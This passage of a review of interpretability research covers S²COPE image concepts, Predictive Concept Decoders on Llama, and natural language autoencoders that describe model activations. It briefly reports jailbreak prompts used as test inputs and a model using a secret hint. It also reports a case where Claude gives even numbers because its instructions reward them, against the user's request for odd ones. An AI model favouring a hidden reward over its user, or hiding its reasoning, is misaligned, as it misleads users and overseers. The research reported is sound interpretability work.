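However, the generator also produced substantially more distinct concepts as training progressed, so the trained version probably had a larger bank. Part of the 14.6 points may therefore come from having more concepts instead of better ones, since even meaningless concepts can raise accuracy when there are enough of them. The table doesn't include the comparison Tapli and colleagues recommend, with an equally long list of irrelevant words.

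On CUB, S²COPE leads its closest competitor, DCLIP, by only 3 points, even though S²COPE fits a classifier to labelled photographs and DCLIP doesn't. DCLIP instead compares each image with a language model's descriptions of the classes.

The *ablations*, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, support the scoring rule. When Xiang and colleagues rewarded descriptions only for matching their own image, the generator wrote generic descriptions and accuracy levelled off early. When they rewarded them only for not matching other images, accuracy collapsed because the generator treated background noise as a real attribute. Comparing descriptions with each other, without CLIP's image embeddings, also worked much worse.

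The other ablations changed the training data and the choice of pairs:

| Version | Accuracy on iNaturalist |
|---|---|
| generator before training | 69.2% |
| trained on 100 images | 76.5% |
| trained on 400 images | 80.4% |
| full version, 1,300 images | 83.5% |
| pairs chosen at random | 81.9% |
| pairs with the narrowest gaps | 76.9% |
| images randomly cropped before scoring | 80.8% |

A hundred unlabelled images gave about half of the total gain. Pairs with similar CLIP scores probably did badly because small differences between the scores are mostly noise.

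The result for cropping is surprising, since self-supervised networks such as DINO depend on altered views of each image. Xiang and colleagues suggest it is better not to decide in advance which changes a concept should ignore. But the difference of 2.7 points is small. Every accuracy they report on this dataset is a multiple of 1/260, so the test set probably has 260 photographs, and the difference amounts to seven of them.

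### Do the descriptions fit the images?

Xiang and colleagues tested the quality of the descriptions on 39 images of wildlife, galaxies and blood cells. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, each image with two lists of concepts, and it chose the list that described the main subject more accurately and specifically. They ran every pair twice, reversing the order of the lists. The model chose S²COPE's list over the untrained generator's in 67 of 78 judgements (85.9%), and over each of the other methods' lists in at least 89.7%. Ten volunteers preferred S²COPE to the untrained generator 96.4% of the time.

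The agreement between people and the model is good evidence that training improved these descriptions. It is weaker evidence about descriptions in general, because the 39 images weren't a random sample. The four other methods were also at a disadvantage, since they build one list for a whole dataset rather than describing individual images. Each judgement was about an entire list, so a list with eight correct concepts and one false one would probably beat a list of vague but correct ones, and a person could choose it without noticing the false one.

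The skin-lesion experiment comes closer to checking individual concepts. Some photographs in the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images, show coloured patches next to the lesion. The patches occur with benign lesions, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign". S²COPE's generator was given no hint that the patches mattered, but it described them in phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

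Xiang and colleagues used these concepts to find the photographs with patches. They grouped similar concepts, kept the ten groups that best separated photographs with patches from those without, and flagged every photograph that scored highly on any of the ten. Of the flagged photographs, 95.5% had patches, and these made up 83.4% of all the photographs with patches. They removed the 6,463 flagged photographs from a set of 29,967 and retrained the classifier.

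Adding a patch to pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had identified correctly changed 74.9% of its answers to "benign" before filtering and 59.9% afterwards. Filtering helped, but the classifier is still far from safe. If the filter's precision and recall hold for the whole training set, about 1,200 images with patches remained in it, all from a collection of benign lesions. The retrained classifier could therefore still learn the same shortcut.

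The experiment also doesn't show that S²COPE's training was necessary. The classifiers before and after filtering used the same trained generator and the same concept bank, so the drop from 74.9% to 59.9% measures the effect of filtering. The generator might have mentioned the patches even before training, since a bright sticker is much easier to notice than the edge of a mole.

Patch detection is the only test in which Xiang and colleagues compared concepts with known labels. They didn't measure concept accuracy on CUB, although its attribute labels probably match many of the concepts in the bank and could be used without new labelling. Where no labels exist, a person could check 100 photographs per concept, as in the precision audit described earlier.

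S²COPE needs no class names or image labels while it learns to write concepts, but the experiments relied on human input elsewhere. The version of CLIP they used had already learned from about two billion captioned images, and Qwen3-VL had also learned from images and text. The final classifiers were trained on task labels, and the skin-lesion experiment also used labels showing which images had patches to choose the concepts for filtering. Without the patch labels, someone would have had to read through the concepts and recognise the patches as a problem, which is feasible for an orange sticker but harder for a subtle difference in lighting.

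### Predictive Concept Decoders

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) use prediction instead of contrast to look for concepts inside a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wanted an assistant that answers questions about what a model is representing, with each answer traceable to a short list of concepts.

They cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two pieces. An *encoder* then takes Llama's activations at each token of the second piece, computes a value for each of 32,768 concepts, and keeps the 16 largest:

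$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b\big)$$

Here $a$ is the list of 4,096 activations at one token, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the 16 surviving concepts back into a list of that length. The *decoder*, a second copy of Llama with some trainable additions, receives these lists in place of the text and has to predict the third piece:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\, a'_1, \dots, a'_{16}\big)$$

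where $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the third piece. Suppose the passage is about a lawsuit. If a concept for legal matters raises the decoder's probability for "plaintiff" from 0.01 to 0.1, the loss for that token falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to pass on whatever helps the decoder most. The limit of 16 applies to each token, so a decoder that reads 16 tokens can receive up to 256 different concepts.

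Many concepts stop being used during training. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of them died out, meaning that they were no longer among the top 16 for any token. Huang and colleagues revived them with an extra loss:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\varepsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a$$

For each $a$, the set $I$ contains the 500 inactive concepts (those unused for the last million tokens) whose directions $w_i$ best match $a$. The loss pushes those directions slightly towards $a$, so the concepts become active in similar contexts. This kept more than 90% of the concepts in use. It also improved the concepts people would read, because inactive concepts tended to have poor descriptions.

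### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Huang and colleagues measured the concepts by correlation score and coverage. The correlation score, from the previous section, rates a concept's description by how well it predicts the concept's activity, and they averaged it over 400 random concepts. Coverage tests whether any single concept can separate users who differ in one respect, such as being married or divorced.

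Both measures improved with more training text but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. SAEs trained on the same text behaved differently:

| What training rewards | Active concepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| predicting later text | 16 | ahead of the SAEs below 36 million tokens, then levels off |
| reconstructing the activations | 50 | behind at first, then overtakes |
| leaving Llama's own predictions unchanged | 16 or 50 | levels off, and coverage gets worse |

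The third row is a hybrid that Huang and colleagues built to find out why their method stopped improving. It is an SAE except that it is trained with the prediction objective, so its similar plateau suggests that this objective is responsible. They suspect that predicting text is too easy. Once the concepts contain enough information for good predictions, training does little to make them represent anything else, while an SAE also has to reconstruct details that don't affect the next few words. Allowing more active concepts helped the SAEs a lot but didn't help the predictive method in early experiments.

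Prediction works better on these measures when there is little text. With more text, an SAE works better and is simpler, because it doesn't need a second language model.

### Answering questions from 16 concepts

After this stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user. The answers came from conversations in which Llama's replies consistently showed an assumption, for example about the user's job. This second stage is therefore supervised, although no person labelled the conversations. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder on 78 attributes and tested it on two others, gender and age.

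With encoders trained on at least 36 million tokens, the decoder was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar decoder that reads the full activations. Reducing each token to 16 concepts therefore lost little accuracy on this task. When Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with their best SAE, accuracy was poor, even though that SAE scored better on interpretability. This suggests that concepts people find easier to interpret are not necessarily more useful to the decoder.

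Harder tests gave mixed results. In one, the decoder had to say what the assistant was thinking about when given a *jailbreak*, a prompt that tricks a model into giving dangerous instructions. For a jailbreak disguised as a dream, the decoder named the harmful request in 50% of cases, while every other method did so in less than 30%. For a more complicated jailbreak, removing the encoder and giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled the success rate. The same change gave the best results in a test of whether Llama had used a secret hint. In both cases, the most accurate answers could not be traced to named concepts, because that requires the encoder.

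The concepts behind an answer can also be puzzling. In one conversation, the user asks about signs of hormonal imbalance, and Llama has information suggesting that the user is male. The decoder's task is to identify which gender Llama assumes. The active concepts that Huang and colleagues consider relevant include one for the name "Jeff" and one for "Luis", though neither name appears in the user's message.

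Perhaps both concepts respond to men in general, and their names are too narrow because a few texts with "Jeff" or "Luis" activated them most strongly. Or they may respond only to something that often occurs near those names. The decoder can use them either way because it has learned what they predict, but a person reading "Jeff" learns little about why the answer was "male". Testing the concepts on other texts about men would show which explanation is right.

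Huang and colleagues found similar mismatches when they added a known concept to Llama's activations and looked up the 16 concepts that matched it best. The list for "denim" included a concept for jeans, but a randomly chosen entry in the list for "dog" was a concept for the characters "(s" in words such as "Color(s)". Both their method and the SAE nearly always returned at least one related concept, but the SAE returned more that were directly relevant.

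They argue that the concepts can still help to check the decoder's answers. Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned dates in about 30% of these cases, while concepts related to dates were active in more than 90%. Earlier research had shown that suppressing date neurons corrects this mistake, which independently supports the date explanation.

A second example is less convincing. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, an active concept had a description covering legal or formal contexts, responsibility and references to future events. A concept that broad might also be active for many harmless requests. The activations may therefore contain something related to law, but this doesn't show that it caused the refusals.

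### Why a useful description can be false

S²COPE and Predictive Concept Decoders share a weakness. They reward a concept for helping to find the right image or predict the right word, and a false description can do this too. The description "red parrot with a crest" helped to find the cardinal, and "Jeff" helped to identify a male user. Contrast-consistent search has a similar problem, since many features besides truth satisfy its loss.

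The weakness is worse for Predictive Concept Decoders, whose training never involves the concepts' names, so swapping two names would not change the loss. In S²COPE, CLIP connects the words to the images, so swapping "crest" and "webbed feet" would usually lower the score. But that connection is only as reliable as CLIP, which performed poorly on many concepts in the tests of machine-written labels.

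In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev uses one model to turn an activation from the language model Qwen3-8B into a short text, and a second model to turn the text back into an activation. The reward is the similarity between the original activation and the reconstruction. This is like checking a translation by translating it back.

By that standard, the texts were excellent. Chalnev took 1,000 activations, reconstructed each one from its text, and looked for the closest original. It was the right one 95.7% of the time. But when GPT-5 tried to answer simple yes-or-no questions from the same texts, it did worse than a linear probe on the activations for every task:

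| Question | Probe | Text description |
|---|---|---|
| Is this about sports? | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 87.0% | 79.5% |
| What is the person's gender? | 96.2% | 70.8% |
| Singular or plural? | 96.7% | 63.4% |
| Which language is it in? | 99.2% | 54.8% |

The probes were trained with labels, so they should do somewhat better. Still, accuracies of 63% and 55% are close to guessing, even though the activations clearly contain the information. The low score for language comes partly from training on English text only, and a version trained on several languages reached 85.5%.

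Picking one activation out of 1,000 takes only about ten well-chosen yes-or-no facts, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A text that gets the topic and structure right can supply those facts and still be wrong about much else. In one example, Alice gives apples to Bob, but the description has Sarah giving away marbles. That description is close enough to reconstruct the activation but useless for learning what the model has represented about Alice.

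Chalnev also points out that the model that writes the descriptions can reason for itself. If it guesses that the original text was an arithmetic problem, it might work out the answer and report it even if the answer wasn't in the activation. In practice, it never gave the correct answer to a multiplication with a two-digit result, although a probe could read the first digit from the same activations every time.

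### The same idea at a larger scale

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same method, developed independently at Anthropic and applied to Claude models. The reconstructions capture 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. The paper states that the loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

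The text stayed readable because both models were first trained on summaries written by Claude, and the first model was then penalised for changing its writing style. The readable style therefore comes from an existing language model. The descriptions still contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the passage didn't mention.

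Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that reappeared at neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This is the best evidence that reconstruction favours true claims, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

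Training a natural language autoencoder for longer can improve its reconstructions while making its descriptions less informative. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations at different stages of the autoencoder's training. The descriptions improved on every test during the first 100 steps. After that, they became worse at revealing when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem, although the reconstructions continued to improve. One likely reason is that the autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well by repeating the text that produced it, which tells the reader nothing new.

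Bazzani and Mossing then trained for 50 more steps with a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones, using a language model as a judge to compare the descriptions with the original text. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they used this reward from the beginning, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is rarely false. The judge also can't check claims about what the model was planning or assuming, because the text doesn't contain that information.

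Interventions can test some of those claims. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet that seemed about to end in "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of Claude's activations, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's activations changed the rhyme about half the time. In another test, Claude gave even numbers when its instructions rewarded them, although the user had asked for odd ones. Editing the description to say that even numbers were penalised made odd answers more common.

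In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the second test connects the activation to Claude's choice, but not that it confirms the description. The activation might contain a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers, and the edit would have the same effect in each case. Their objection is sound, but it matters less to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour than to someone who will use the description to explain it.
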